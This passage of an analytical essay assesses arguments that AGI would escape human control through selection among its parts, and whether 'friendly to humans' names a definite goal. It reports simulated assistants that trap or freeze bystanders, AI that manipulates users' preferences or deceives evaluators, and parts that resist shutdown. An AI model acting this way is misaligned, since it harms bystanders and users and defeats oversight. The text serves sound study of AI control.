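Today, an AI system that escaped its developers would still need people to run power stations and make computer chips. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, argues that if machines could do all of this themselves, they would gradually make the Earth uninhabitable for humans, even if their designers had given them friendly goals. His theory is called substrate-needs convergence, where "substrate" means the physical material a thing is made of. Remmelt Ellen, who studied the argument with Landry, has explained and defended it online. If they are right, selection among machine parts, rather than the designers, will determine what an AGI does in the long run, so premise 3 of the control argument is true.

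### The argument in steps

Landry and Ellen use "AGI" to mean machinery that learns and can make and replace all its own parts without human help. This is more demanding than matching humans at cognitive tasks, since a brilliant chatbot may be unable to mine copper. Their argument has six steps:

1. An AGI consists of many software and hardware parts, which change as it learns, repairs itself and builds replacements.
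2. Its control system can sense, model and correct only some of the effects these parts have on the world.
3. Some uncorrected effects help the parts that caused them to last longer or multiply, so those parts become more common.
4. No control system can hold back this selection indefinitely.
5. Machines need different conditions from living things.
6. Selection will therefore move the environment out of the range in which humans can survive, whatever goals the AGI started with.

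For example, suppose an AGI runs thousands of solar-panel factories on slightly different versions of a program. One version happens to clear nearby woodland sooner than the others. Factories that use it make more panels, and the extra electricity goes into building more factories that run the same version. The woodland shrinks, although no version has the goal of shrinking it.

This differs from the better-known idea of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek resources to achieve them. An AGI with the goal of proving theorems might take over farmland for data centres to run more computers. In the solar-panel example, no agent needs to have the goal of acquiring more land. Ellen compares the process to the evolution of feathers, which dinosaurs did not grow in order to fly. Designers could in principle prevent the takeover of the farmland by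 giving the AGI the goal of looking after farmers' interests, but according to Landry and Ellen, good goals would only delay the loss of the woodland.

### Whether machines and people need different worlds

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Will Petillo's summary of the theory, which Ellen helped to edit, treats step 5 as uncontroversial. Petillo points out that the temperatures and chemicals used to make silicon wafers would kill a person. But people can work safely a few metres from a 1,000°C furnace because the heat stays inside it, and most finished computers run well at room temperature. Machines and people could therefore share a planet if the machines contained their harmful effects and did not grow too much.

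Growth in machines' energy use matters because of waste heat. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. If machines started at that level and increased their use by 3% a year, after about 140 years it would equal 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The heat could warm the planet by a degree or two, unless the energy came from sunlight the Earth would have absorbed anyway, and the growth might continue beyond that point.

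Living things have changed the planet by accident before. About 2.4 billion years ago, microbes that gave off oxygen as waste began to fill the air with it, which probably poisoned many other microbes. Some microbes that cannot tolerate oxygen survive where there is little of it, such as in mud and in our intestines. If machines made the environment unlivable for people, we would have a harder time finding such refuges.

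### Whether control must fall short

Step 4 is the most doubtful. In Petillo's version, an AGI would need more control to preserve its goals than any system can have. He does not try to prove this and says he is arguing only that the theory is plausible. In the comments on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Ellen agrees with readers that the argument depends on this step. When one reader asks for the proof, Ellen replies that it uses an unfamiliar analytical language and that readers must first understand the overall shape of the argument.

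Ellen (2025) does give an informal reason in *Some mistakes in thinking about AGI evolution and control*, arguing that an AGI's control system works only through its computing and hardware, while evolution works through every interaction between the AGI's parts and their surroundings. An AGI cannot correct effects it does not detect, but those effects can still help its parts multiply.

However, a controller need not track every effect. An AGI could keep the air breathable by measuring oxygen levels and replacing any oxygen that was lost, without knowing which of a million machines had used it. Ellen accepts that an AGI could measure temperature and pressure, but thinks people also depend on innumerable other conditions that it could not control. Some of these might be conditions nobody had thought to measure. People used CFCs for over 40 years before realising that these chemicals threatened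 the ozone layer, although they did find out in time.

Petillo's own reason is that small errors can grow. The random movements of gas molecules average out, so we can predict a gas's pressure without following each molecule. But when three bodies orbit one another, a tiny error in measuring their positions can grow until predictions of their motion are useless. Petillo thinks an AGI's effects on the world may be more like the motion of the three bodies.

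Even then, control may be possible without long-range prediction. The James Webb Space Telescope is in an unstable orbit, where small errors grow exponentially. Its operators keep it there with small thruster firings, which they plan about every three weeks. They can measure and correct each error while it is still small, so they don't have to predict the telescope's path years ahead.

In the same comments, Landry gives the example of a Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight in January 2024 because workers had not replaced the bolts that held it. Boeing had procedures to prevent this, and had strengthened its controls after two earlier crashes. Landry concludes that control fails wherever nobody thought to look. But all 177 people aboard survived, because the aircraft could withstand the loss of the panel and the pilots knew how to respond. Inevitable errors therefore need not be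 fatal, though it is harder to know whether an AGI's errors would leave anyone time to respond.

Landry also cites a mathematical result close to Rice's theorem. Like that theorem, it does not rule out showing that one particular design is safe.

### Selection when copies are nearly exact

A simple calculation shows how powerful selection can be. Suppose that one in a million of an AGI's parts is a variant that multiplies 1% faster per generation than the rest. The ratio of variants to other parts then grows by 1% each generation, and the two are equal after n generations, where

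1.01ⁿ = 1,000,000.

This gives n = ln 1,000,000 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 1,390, so the variant becomes the majority after about 1,400 generations.

If inspectors find and remove 2% of the variants in each generation, the ratio changes by a factor of 1.01 × 0.98 ≈ 0.99. It therefore shrinks by about 1% per generation and halves roughly every 68 generations. The variant dies out even though the inspectors miss 98 in every 100. Incomplete control can therefore stop a variant from spreading, provided that it removes copies faster than selection increases their share.

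Ellen replies that correction favours variants that escape detection. If one in every 1,000 of the original variants has a form that the inspectors cannot recognise, that form keeps its full 1% advantage and becomes the majority after about 2,100 generations. Petillo compares this to cancer. The immune system destroys most cells that become cancerous, but some resist it and kill the patient. Inspectors would therefore have to keep improving their tests, or look for any variant that is spreading as well as for known faults.

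New variants must also arise and pass on their advantage. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that competition between things that copy themselves is not enough for evolution to produce complex adaptations. He relies on the biologist George Price's equation, which in its simplest form is

change in a trait's average = covariance of relative fitness and the trait.

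Fitness here means success in leaving copies, and the covariance is large only if the trait varies a lot and this variation strongly affects fitness. If the copies are nearly identical, selection has little effect. Yudkowsky adds that the trait must pass accurately through many generations, with frequent births.

Yudkowsky applies this to tiny machines that build copies of themselves. Their designers could encrypt the building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole text. A copying error would almost always produce a useless machine. Errors in assembly might still pass from one machine to the next without changing the instructions, but he expects any advantage they give to be minute. He imagines a machine that copies itself every 999.99999 seconds when the others take 1,000. If one machine in a million were the faster kind, that kind would need about 2 billion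 doublings to become the majority. But starting from a single machine, 266 doublings would produce roughly as many machines as there are atoms in the visible universe. The machines would run out of material long before the faster kind took over, and after that selection could continue only as old machines broke down and were replaced.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay points out that disaster may not require a complex adaptation. If machines have a circuit that stops them from copying themselves indefinitely, one mutation that breaks it could be enough, and it would also give the mutant an enormous advantage.

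Ellen instead replies that an AGI has to learn, so its software cannot stay the same. Designers might encrypt its goals and safety rules and let everything else change. But Petillo notes that a part can have new effects just because the system connects it to other parts. A smoke alarm can work exactly as before and still fail to prevent a fire if someone rewires the sprinklers. Accurate copying therefore protects the rules without ensuring that they keep their effect.

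*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that propose new programs as their successors, while people decide how much computing power to give those programs. Fitness need not increase in this model. If every AI has only one possible successor, and each successor is less fit than the last, fitness can fall towards zero. But Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest level any program can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants stay like itself. So exact copying can also help selection by preserving a successful variant.

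*The selfish machine*, an essay on AI and natural selection, makes the related point that the basic conditions for selection are only a minimum, and cases that meet them differ in how closely they fit the pattern of natural selection. Step 3 may therefore be true of almost any AGI, whether the selection would be strong or negligible.

### Whether machines could restrain themselves

A reader who debated the theory with Ellen suggested that AGIs might have an instinct against pollution, or a culture that forbids exploiting living things. He cited India as a precedent, where most Hindus do not eat cows although they could. Ellen replied that cows and people need similar environments and benefit each other, and that some people in India slaughter cows anyway. Ellen argued that almost all machines would have to show restraint, because the few that did not could keep growing until they killed everyone.

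*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety* similarly claims that even if machines lived apart from people, the barrier between them would have to stay perfect forever, because one pinhole could let through a kind of machine that consumed all living things.

But a barrier that lets some invaders through can still work if someone removes them. The Canadian province of Alberta has kept itself almost free of rats since the 1950s, although rats keep arriving from outside. Patrols search the border area and kill small groups of rats before they spread. This might fail against invaders more intelligent than the patrols, but an AGI could use patrol machines as intelligent as the invaders.

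Another critic, who writes as Dakara, notes that people are having fewer children even though evolution favours reproduction. A species can therefore act against selection for a time, but the effect may not last. The Amish, a Christian community in North America, have large families and keep most of their children in the faith. Their numbers have grown from roughly 5,000 in the early 20th century to about 400,000. They are still about one in 1,000 Americans, and their families may become smaller, but their growth shows how a group that keeps having many children can become a larger share of the population when most people have fewer.

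Selection works against restraint only if restraint is a disadvantage. Farmers have bred cattle to be much tamer than their wild ancestors by choosing which animals reproduce. If a community of machines denied spare parts to any factory that poisoned a river, the careful factories would multiply instead. Ellen objects that selection will remove such controls because they make an AGI less able to grow. That would follow if the AGI competed with others without them, or if its own parts could disable them, but not merely because the controls limited its growth.

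For now, people play the farmer's part because they decide which AI systems get resources. Harris warns that if an AI can gain resources by deceiving the people who judge it, selection will favour deception as well as ability. He suggests relying on objective tests rather than human judgment. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, study profit-seeking firms that use AI to produce more AI. They find that machines programmed to distort production in favour of machines could displace those that produce efficiently, and they stress that transparency is important in preventing this. For example, a firm can stop using a machine that orders too many computer chips only if it can see that the machine is doing so.

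### Whether one coordinated system would face selection

Selection needs a population, and Petillo argues that even an AGI with no rivals is one, because it is made up of parts as a body is made up of cells. A singleton, a single agency able to settle all major coordination problems, could therefore suffer something like cancer.

Petillo also claims that an AGI's complexity increases faster than its ability to control itself. He admits that the mathematics is beyond what he understands or can write about. Animals show that the claim is not a general law. An elephant has dozens of times as many cells as a person, yet elephants seem to die of cancer less often. One likely reason is that they have about 20 copies of a gene that helps to stop damaged cells from multiplying, whereas people have one. But elephants evolved this defence over millions of years, as those that died young of cancer left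 fewer offspring. A lone AGI would have to get its defences right without such selection.

Dakara proposes that an AGI could give itself 100 layers of defence, each reporting any other that went wrong. If ten layers each had a 10% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all ten failing together would be one in 10 billion. But if there were also a one in 1,000 chance that a shared flaw made all ten fail, the overall risk would be at least one in 1,000, and adding more layers with the same flaw would not reduce it. Landry similarly objects that extra layers do not help if they all leave out the same important feature of the world. Ellen adds that backups work well in aircraft partly because the software is not constantly changing. Designers could reduce the risk of shared flaws by making the layers very different, but they could not be sure they had removed every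 one.

### How long "eventually" is

One commenter on Petillo's summary objects that everything possible happens in infinite time, so a proof about the distant future would matter little. In the example of the 1% advantage, the time required depends on the length of a generation. The 1,400 generations take less than four years if each lasts a day, as it might for software, but 14,000 years if each lasts ten years, as it might for factories. With an advantage of 0.01%, either process would take about 100 times as long.

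Landry expects near-total human extinction within the next few hundred years, and Ellen cites his estimate of less than 500 years. In *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, Ellen accepts that natural selection took about four billion years to produce a species able to destroy itself. But machines could copy code almost instantly, build new hardware in days or months, and reuse abilities people had already given them. These are good reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals, but a figure of 500 years would also require estimates of how often harmful variants arise, how much advantage they gain, and how many escape correction.

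An AGI that is almost certain to lose control of its parts eventually could still be safe for a very long time. If the chance of losing control were one in a million each year, it would almost certainly happen within ten million years, but the chance over the next 1,000 years would be only about 0.1%. Dakara argues that people should compare this risk with their chances of surviving without an AGI, since an AGI could protect them from other dangers in the meantime.

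### A risk but not a proven impossibility

*Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, claims that a self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with biological life is "impossible in principle". The published arguments do not establish this, because they do not show that selection must defeat every control system. The danger they describe is real, but nobody knows how large it is. The arguments also do not establish premise 3, because designers who could build lasting defences against selection would still influence an AGI's long-run conduct.

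The danger gives people a reason to keep AGI dependent on them. Petillo argues that humans hold back from destroying the natural environment because they need it to be healthy, and that self-sufficient machines would have no such restraint. But machines that needed human workers to make their chips would harm themselves by killing those workers. Dakara thinks a friendly AGI might choose to stop improving itself or to remain less complex, and Petillo considers whether it might refuse to automate some tasks to stay dependent on people. He replies that someone else would then build an AGI without these limits. Competing developers may well do this, but they could prevent it by agreeing on limits and enforcing them.

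Another commenter suggests that a friendly AGI that accepted the theory would shut itself down to protect people. Petillo thinks this might work while the AGI was still in a laboratory, but that once it had spread across the world, the parts hardest to switch off would be the ones that survived.

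## Whether "friendly to humans" describes a definite goal

Even if designers could give an AGI any goal and protect it from every later change, they would still have to decide what the goal should be. The target argument is that "friendly to humans" does not specify one, because people want different things, what helps one person may harm another, and the larger system keeps changing what people want. Bruiger (2021) concludes in *The Value Alignment Problem* that the "real" problem is how to align the values of human beings.

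### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to decide what an AGI should work on first.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Curing diseases | Ending poverty | Restoring forests |
| Ben | Ending poverty | Restoring forests | Curing diseases |
| Chloe | Restoring forests | Curing diseases | Ending poverty |

Ana and Chloe prefer curing diseases to ending poverty. Ana and Ben prefer ending poverty to restoring forests. But Ben and Chloe prefer restoring forests to curing diseases, so the majority's preferences are circular even though each person's ranking is consistent. If the three vote on two projects and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the result.

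The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking without cycles. In its standard form, his theorem is that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
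- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

The theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, but many actual disagreements are easier to settle. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are choosing how long to delay an AGI's release. Their favourite delays are 2, 5 and 9 months, and each prefers a delay closer to their favourite. Five months then beats each of the others by two votes to one, and there is no cycle.

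Arrow's rules also ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose each person gives the three projects points out of ten. Ana gives diseases 10, poverty 8 and forests 0. Ben gives poverty 10, forests 5 and diseases 0, and Chloe gives forests 10, diseases 6 and poverty 5. These scores fit the rankings in the table, but ending poverty now wins with 23 points, against 16 for diseases and 15 for forests. The method is fair only if a point means the same to each of them, and Arrow doubted that anyone could compare different people's satisfaction. Still, people often make rough comparisons, for example when they give up a seat on the bus to someone on crutches.

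### Agreement about the worst outcomes

Sornette, Lera and Wu (*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, 2026) draw a much stronger conclusion from Arrow's theorem. They argue that humanity has no consistent objective, so it is a mistake to think of alignment as making AI serve humanity's best interests. Most of their evidence is historical. The industrial revolutions made some regions rich while bringing terrible working conditions and colonial exploitation to others. Even nuclear deterrence, in their view, depends on threats and mutual fear, not a shared goal. An AI system that raised productivity might likewise enrich the wealthiest 0.01% and leave many other people poorer, and whether that was good would depend on whose welfare one counted.

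They add that societies have survived these conflicts partly because decisions took time and their effects often stayed local. AGI would speed up decisions and connect economies more tightly, so incompatible goals might clash before institutions could adapt.

This history is good evidence that humanity is not a single agent with a single goal. But something can be good for a group that has no common goal. A plumber who fixes a family's boiler helps all of them, even if they never agree about where to go on holiday. Sornette and colleagues accept that life expectancy and material productivity have risen, which they attribute to technology and institutions, but they stress that the gains are uneven and reversible. If they are right, people have become better off without first agreeing on what they wanted.

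People can also disagree about the best outcome while agreeing about the worst. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox. If we add "kill everyone" to the AGI's possible projects, Ana, Ben and Chloe all put it last, so it loses every vote three to nil and cannot be part of a cycle. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, similarly proposed requiring less consensus to prevent a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one.

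Sornette and colleagues grant that people share the aim that humanity should survive, and that every moral system has to account for suffering. They object that survival is only a "negative constraint", which does not help anyone choose between the futures it allows. They could add that people who agree about the worst outcome may disagree about how much risk of it to accept. A dying patient might accept a 5% chance that an AGI kills everyone if it would otherwise find a cure, while a healthy 20-year-old might refuse a 1% chance. Agreement about catastrophe therefore gives designers part of a goal, and they need another way to settle the rest.

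### Helping one person at another's expense

Two people with harmless goals can still get in each other's way. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated agents on a 5 × 5 grid. A "user" and a "bystander" each walk towards a target square, score a point for reaching it, and get a new target. Walls and boxes block their way. An AI assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, and nothing in its training rewards or penalises it for what happens to the bystander.

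Yang and colleagues measured how much influence each agent had over its future, which they call "empowerment". They defined it as

E = I(A₀, A₁, A₂; S₃ | S₀),

where S₀ is the state of the grid now, A₀, A₁ and A₂ are the agent's next three moves, and S₃ is the state after those moves. I stands for mutual information, which here means how much the agent's moves reveal about the state that follows.

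For example, if a bystander picks at random among four moves that lead to four different squares, the move carries log₂4 = 2 bits of information about where the bystander ends up. If boxes block two of the moves, those moves both leave the bystander in place, and the information falls to 1.5 bits. A bystander with boxes on all four sides has zero bits, because every move has the same result.

The assistant "disempowers" the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode is lower than with an assistant that acts at random. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of assistant, each on 100 randomly generated layouts. They trained each kind in two ways, either to increase the user's empowerment or to work out the user's goal and help achieve it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

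| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The assistants did this in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's target, could not pull them back, and then stood on the target for the rest of the episode. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant serving the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other training method assumed that the bystander would move at random, which gave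 the assistant less reason to stop it.

The percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence, not how much. The simulated bystanders also could not learn to work around the assistant, though people might. And losing influence is not always bad for someone, since a lock on the medicine cabinet reduces a toddler's options but may save the toddler's life. Still, the experiment shows that an assistant can harm a bystander without aiming to, and that the harm depends heavily on what its designers ask it to do.

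In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and a bystander's empowerment. They looked at 106 layouts in which an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the others, but the user reached fewer targets. The sum gave the user and the bystander equal weight, and Yang and colleagues say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

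The choice of weights matters less for some decisions than for others. Suppose the following numbers show how well each person's life would go under three plans.

| | User | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 5 | 4 |
| Plan A | 10 | 2 |
| Plan B | 7 | 6 |
| Plan C | 4 | 1 |

Let w be the weight of the bystander's welfare compared with the user's. Plan A scores higher than plan B if 10 + 2w is greater than 7 + 6w, that is, if w is below 0.75. People who disagree about w may therefore disagree about these two plans. But plan C is worse for both people than having no assistant, so no value of w makes it worth choosing.

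Plan A raises the total from 9 to 12 but harms the bystander. It is friendly if the word means good for people as a whole, but not if it means good for each person. Plan B is friendly in both senses. Designers must therefore say which sense they mean when there are conflicts between people, but these conflicts do not make the word meaningless.

### Values that an AGI could change

The values people take from their culture change with circumstances. Sornette and colleagues mention societies that abandoned old people in times of chronic scarcity and considered this virtuous. They also point out that during the COVID-19 pandemic, democracies that had prized privacy and free movement quickly began to treat contact tracing and lockdowns as moral duties.

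Values can come from outside and still be a person's own. Children learn language from other people, but they can use it to say new things and to disagree with those who taught them. The harder problem is that an AGI might become one of the strongest influences on people's values, and could then make people satisfied by changing what they want.

For example, suppose a woman rates an evening with friends at 8 out of 10 and an evening of short videos at 4. Over a year, her AI assistant encourages her to watch more videos, until she rates friends at 3 and videos at 9. If the assistant's goal is to give her evenings that she rates highly, it has succeeded by changing her ratings, since her evenings have gone from 8 to 9. By her original ratings, they have gone from 8 to 4.

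Forbidding all influence would not solve this. A boy who rates toys at 7 and books at 2 may rate books at 9 after someone teaches him to read, and few people would say his teacher manipulated him. The ratings follow much the same pattern whether someone is helped or manipulated, so they cannot be used to tell the two apart.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, trace the difficulty to the fact that a list of preferences records what people choose but not why. Someone who puts work before friends looks the same on such a list whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. Edelman and colleagues are particularly worried about "value collapse", in which people drift from a rich set of values towards thin goals that are easy to optimise. For instance, a man who buys a step counter because he enjoys walking in the woods might end up pacing around his kitchen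 to reach 10,000 steps.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll, Davis Foote, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed mathematically that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an AI system for influencing its users in ways the users may not want. They then compared eight definitions of alignment that allow preferences to change, and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or made the AI too cautious to be much use.

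How a change in values happened may still show whether it was a good one. Edelman and colleagues suggest that a new value can be an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in an old one. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact may come to see that both matter as ways of respecting the listener, which helps them decide when each should come first. Likewise, people who turned against slavery could appeal to general moral principles, so their new view was more than a matter of taste.

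This test is fallible, because a member of a cult may also say that joining corrected an error. One can also ask whether the person would have agreed to the change if someone had accurately described it beforehand, and whether they can still hear from critics and leave. Young children can't say whether they would have agreed, so their parents and teachers have to judge for them and sometimes get it wrong. Even so, an AI system could not pass these tests just by satisfying the user.

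### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a friendly AI should start from humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they were wiser. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, which is to take box A, from his volition, which is to have box B.

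In the full proposal, the AI would also predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be. For example, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, killing Steve is not part of his volition. And the AI would predict how people would change through living and arguing with one another, rather than what each would conclude alone.

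"Coherent" means the AI acts on wishes that many people would share and few would strongly oppose. Unlike in a simple majority vote, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Where people's future decisions are unpredictable, the AI should leave their options open. If their wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should fail visibly and safely.

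This proposal mainly addresses disagreement. Some disputes would disappear if everyone knew the facts, and the AI would not impose a solution to the rest. It also allows for moral progress. Yudkowsky recalls how recently black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and asks which of today's ordinary practices will horrify later generations.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, doubts that the extrapolation would converge. A prediction of humanity's future is a range of possible futures with different probabilities, and there may be no set of wishes that fits them all. Someone who reads Marx before Hayek, for example, might end up with different convictions from someone who reads Hayek first. If the extrapolation did not converge, a safe shutdown would avoid a bad guess, but Hibbard notes that this would not stop others from building a superintelligent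 AI in some other way. Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, goes further and denies that human preferences can be made coherent, because they "contradict wildly and manifestly".

Hibbard also objects that the theory assumes a "final" state of humanity, whereas history has always left room for further progress. He would prefer a continuing interaction between people and the AI. Yudkowsky partly anticipated this by treating the extrapolation as a starting point. It would first be used to find out what procedure people would want, which might be quite different from the initial one. But the AI would still be predicting people's decisions instead of waiting for them to decide, and some people might want to decide for themselves.

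The proposal is weakest in addressing the worry about where values come from. The extrapolation begins with people as their societies have made them, and programmers choose how it proceeds. Yudkowsky admits that different reasonable starting methods might lead to different final answers.

### Assistance games

Stuart Russell's approach in *Human Compatible* (2019) does not require anyone to work out humanity's wishes in advance. Bruiger summarises its three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Researchers call the resulting interaction between person and machine an assistance game. The off-switch game is a simple related game.

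Suppose a household robot thinks it equally likely that its owner prefers tea or coffee, and assumes that she picks the drink she prefers 80% of the time. If she picks tea, the probability that she prefers it rises from 50% to

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%.

If she picks tea again, it rises to about 94%. The robot never becomes certain, so it has a reason to keep watching and to ask before it throws away the coffee.

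This lets a machine start without a complete definition of "friendly" and keep learning as a person's preferences change. But Bruiger objects that people behave inconsistently and that their behaviour always has more than one possible interpretation. If the owner chose her drinks at random, the robot would learn nothing from her choices. He also expects serving humanity at large to be far harder than serving a single person.

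The experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this last point. Assistants that inferred one user's goals disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts when they could freeze the bystander. A machine that serves several people needs a rule for weighing their interests, and uncertainty about what each person wants does not provide one. That uncertainty also does not stop the machine from influencing them. A robot could make its owner's preferences very easy to satisfy by getting her to like whatever was easiest to make. Russell was among the researchers who worked with Carroll on this problem.

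### Full-stack alignment

Edelman and colleagues think researchers must align institutions as well as AI systems with what people value, a project they call "full-stack alignment". Their main example is a social media user who wants meaningful connection. The platform's algorithm measures this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the stock market as quarterly revenue, but none of these figures shows whether the user has found that connection.

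"Full-Stack Alignment" proposes that institutions and AI systems use "thick models of value", which record why something matters to people and how it relates to their other values. These models would limit what counts as a value, much as grammar limits what counts as a sentence, without specifying which values people should have.

Oliver Klingefjord and others developed a method that involves asking people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants might begin with slogans such as "pro-life" or "pro-choice". A chatbot then interviews them about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some who had wanted to quote the Bible at her turned out to care about whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that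 situation. A computer combines these judgments into a network and identifies the values that people consider wisest.

Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of a representative sample of Americans considered both the process and its result fair, even if their own value did not win. Klingefjord is a main contributor to *Full-Stack Alignment*, so this is not an independent assessment. Agreement that a process was fair does not show that its result was right, and people in other countries might have answered differently. But the finding suggests that people who disagree about an answer can often agree on how to choose one.

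The proposal also addresses harm to third parties, because it would change what companies gain from causing such harm. For example, an AI "market intermediary" could negotiate for thousands of customers and pay a gym according to how much healthier and livelier its members felt, not how many had signed up. This would work only if the gym could not manipulate the measure. Edelman and colleagues treat preventing such manipulation as an open problem and describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical".

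### The comparison with "healthy"

The word "healthy" raises many of the same difficulties. It is vague, because there is no exact point at which health ends. When American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130 in 2017, about 30 million more Americans met the definition. Health also covers several things that we cannot always rank against each other. Nobody can say in general whether a fast runner with asthma is healthier than a slow one with a bad back. Ideas of health also change. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973.

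Health is a vague and plural idea, but it is still coherent. Doctors know that pneumonia is bad for people, and they can treat it without first deciding what perfect health would be. "Friendly to humans" is similar. An AGI that killed everyone would clearly be unfriendly, and one that cured malaria without harming anybody or taking away their choices would clearly be friendly, at least in that respect. Reasonable people will disagree about many cases in between, but the idea still has clear cases, unlike an incoherent idea such as a square circle.

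The target argument therefore does not show that human-friendly AGI is an incoherent idea, but it does give designers a good reason not to build an AGI that pursues a single measure of human welfare as hard as it can. Such a machine would have to settle every disputed comparison between people and between values, and it might exploit any mistake in the measure. For example, a doctor whose only goal was to lower a patient's blood pressure could achieve it by letting the patient die.

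A more modest AGI could avoid the outcomes that nearly everyone rejects, make the improvements that hardly anyone has reason to refuse, and leave other choices to people. This approach broadly resembles bounded alignment. Such an AGI would not need a complete ranking of possible futures, but people would have to remain able to make the choices it left to them.

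## Whether an AGI could be friendly without being under human control

An AGI could leave most choices to people even if nobody could overrule it. According to premise 4 of the control argument, nobody could design such an AGI to be friendly, because that would require controlling its long-run conduct. But people often do well in the care of someone they do not control.

### Doctors, trustees, parents and pet owners

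Few patients could direct their own treatment or even judge it. But a patient can refuse a treatment, consult another doctor or leave, and a medical regulator can ban a bad doctor from practising. These protections work only if somebody notices a problem. The British doctor Harold Shipman murdered about 250 patients between 1975 and 1998. His patients were free to leave but did not know they had reason to, and the police dropped their first investigation for lack of evidence.

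A trustee manages property for someone else, such as a ten-year-old who has inherited a house. The child cannot dismiss the trustee or leave the arrangement before adulthood, so the main protection is review. The trustee must keep accounts, and a court can remove a trustee who steals.

A baby can neither leave its parents nor complain about them to anyone else. Most babies are safe because their parents love them and are miserable when they suffer. If that love is missing or isn't enough, relatives, doctors or social workers may step in. The child will also grow up and be able to leave.

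A dog depends on its owner, who decides what it eats, whether it breeds and often when it dies. Laws against cruelty give it some protection, and many owners are devoted to their dogs. But people can love an animal and still harm it by reshaping it to suit their taste, as breeders have done by giving pugs such short muzzles that many struggle to breathe.

People would lack most of these protections under an AGI that ran the whole world. They would have nowhere else to go. A court can remove a trustee because the police can enforce its order, but they could not enforce an order against an AGI stronger than they were. The AGI would also share few of our needs, since it would not get ill or go hungry. Its designers would have to give it the concern for people that evolution gave most parents for their children.

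A weaker AGI could leave more of the protections in place. Independent evaluators could inspect it, and people could switch to a competitor's system if that system did not have the same flaws.

### Setting a character and keeping control

Parents influence their children's character long after they stop controlling them. Designers might likewise give an AGI a good character and then stop controlling it. Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, distinguishes the problem of keeping AI under human control from that of aligning it.

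A pigeon racer who releases a bird 300 kilometres from home cannot steer it, but can usually count on it to return. The racer achieves a chosen goal fairly reliably by picking and training the bird, which corrects for the wind on its own.

Premise 4 can therefore mean two things. It may mean that designers must be able to steer the AGI throughout its existence. That is false, because an AGI with good and lasting goals could stay friendly after its designers had died. Or it may mean that when designers build the AGI, they must be able to count on its long-run effects being good. That is close to true by definition, since otherwise any good effects would be a matter of luck.

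On this second reading, the control argument needs premise 3 to show that the larger system would override any character an AGI starts with. That character could be lost gradually. Suppose an AGI rewrites itself 1,000 times, and each rewrite has a one in 1,000 chance of spoiling its goals. The chance that its goals survive is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it checks every rewrite and catches 99 in 100 of the harmful ones, the chance rises to about 99%. But the AGI must keep the goal of checking its rewrites, and a single harmful rewrite could remove that goal. Corrigibility would help, because people could then repair goals that the AGI had failed to protect.

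### Bounded alignment

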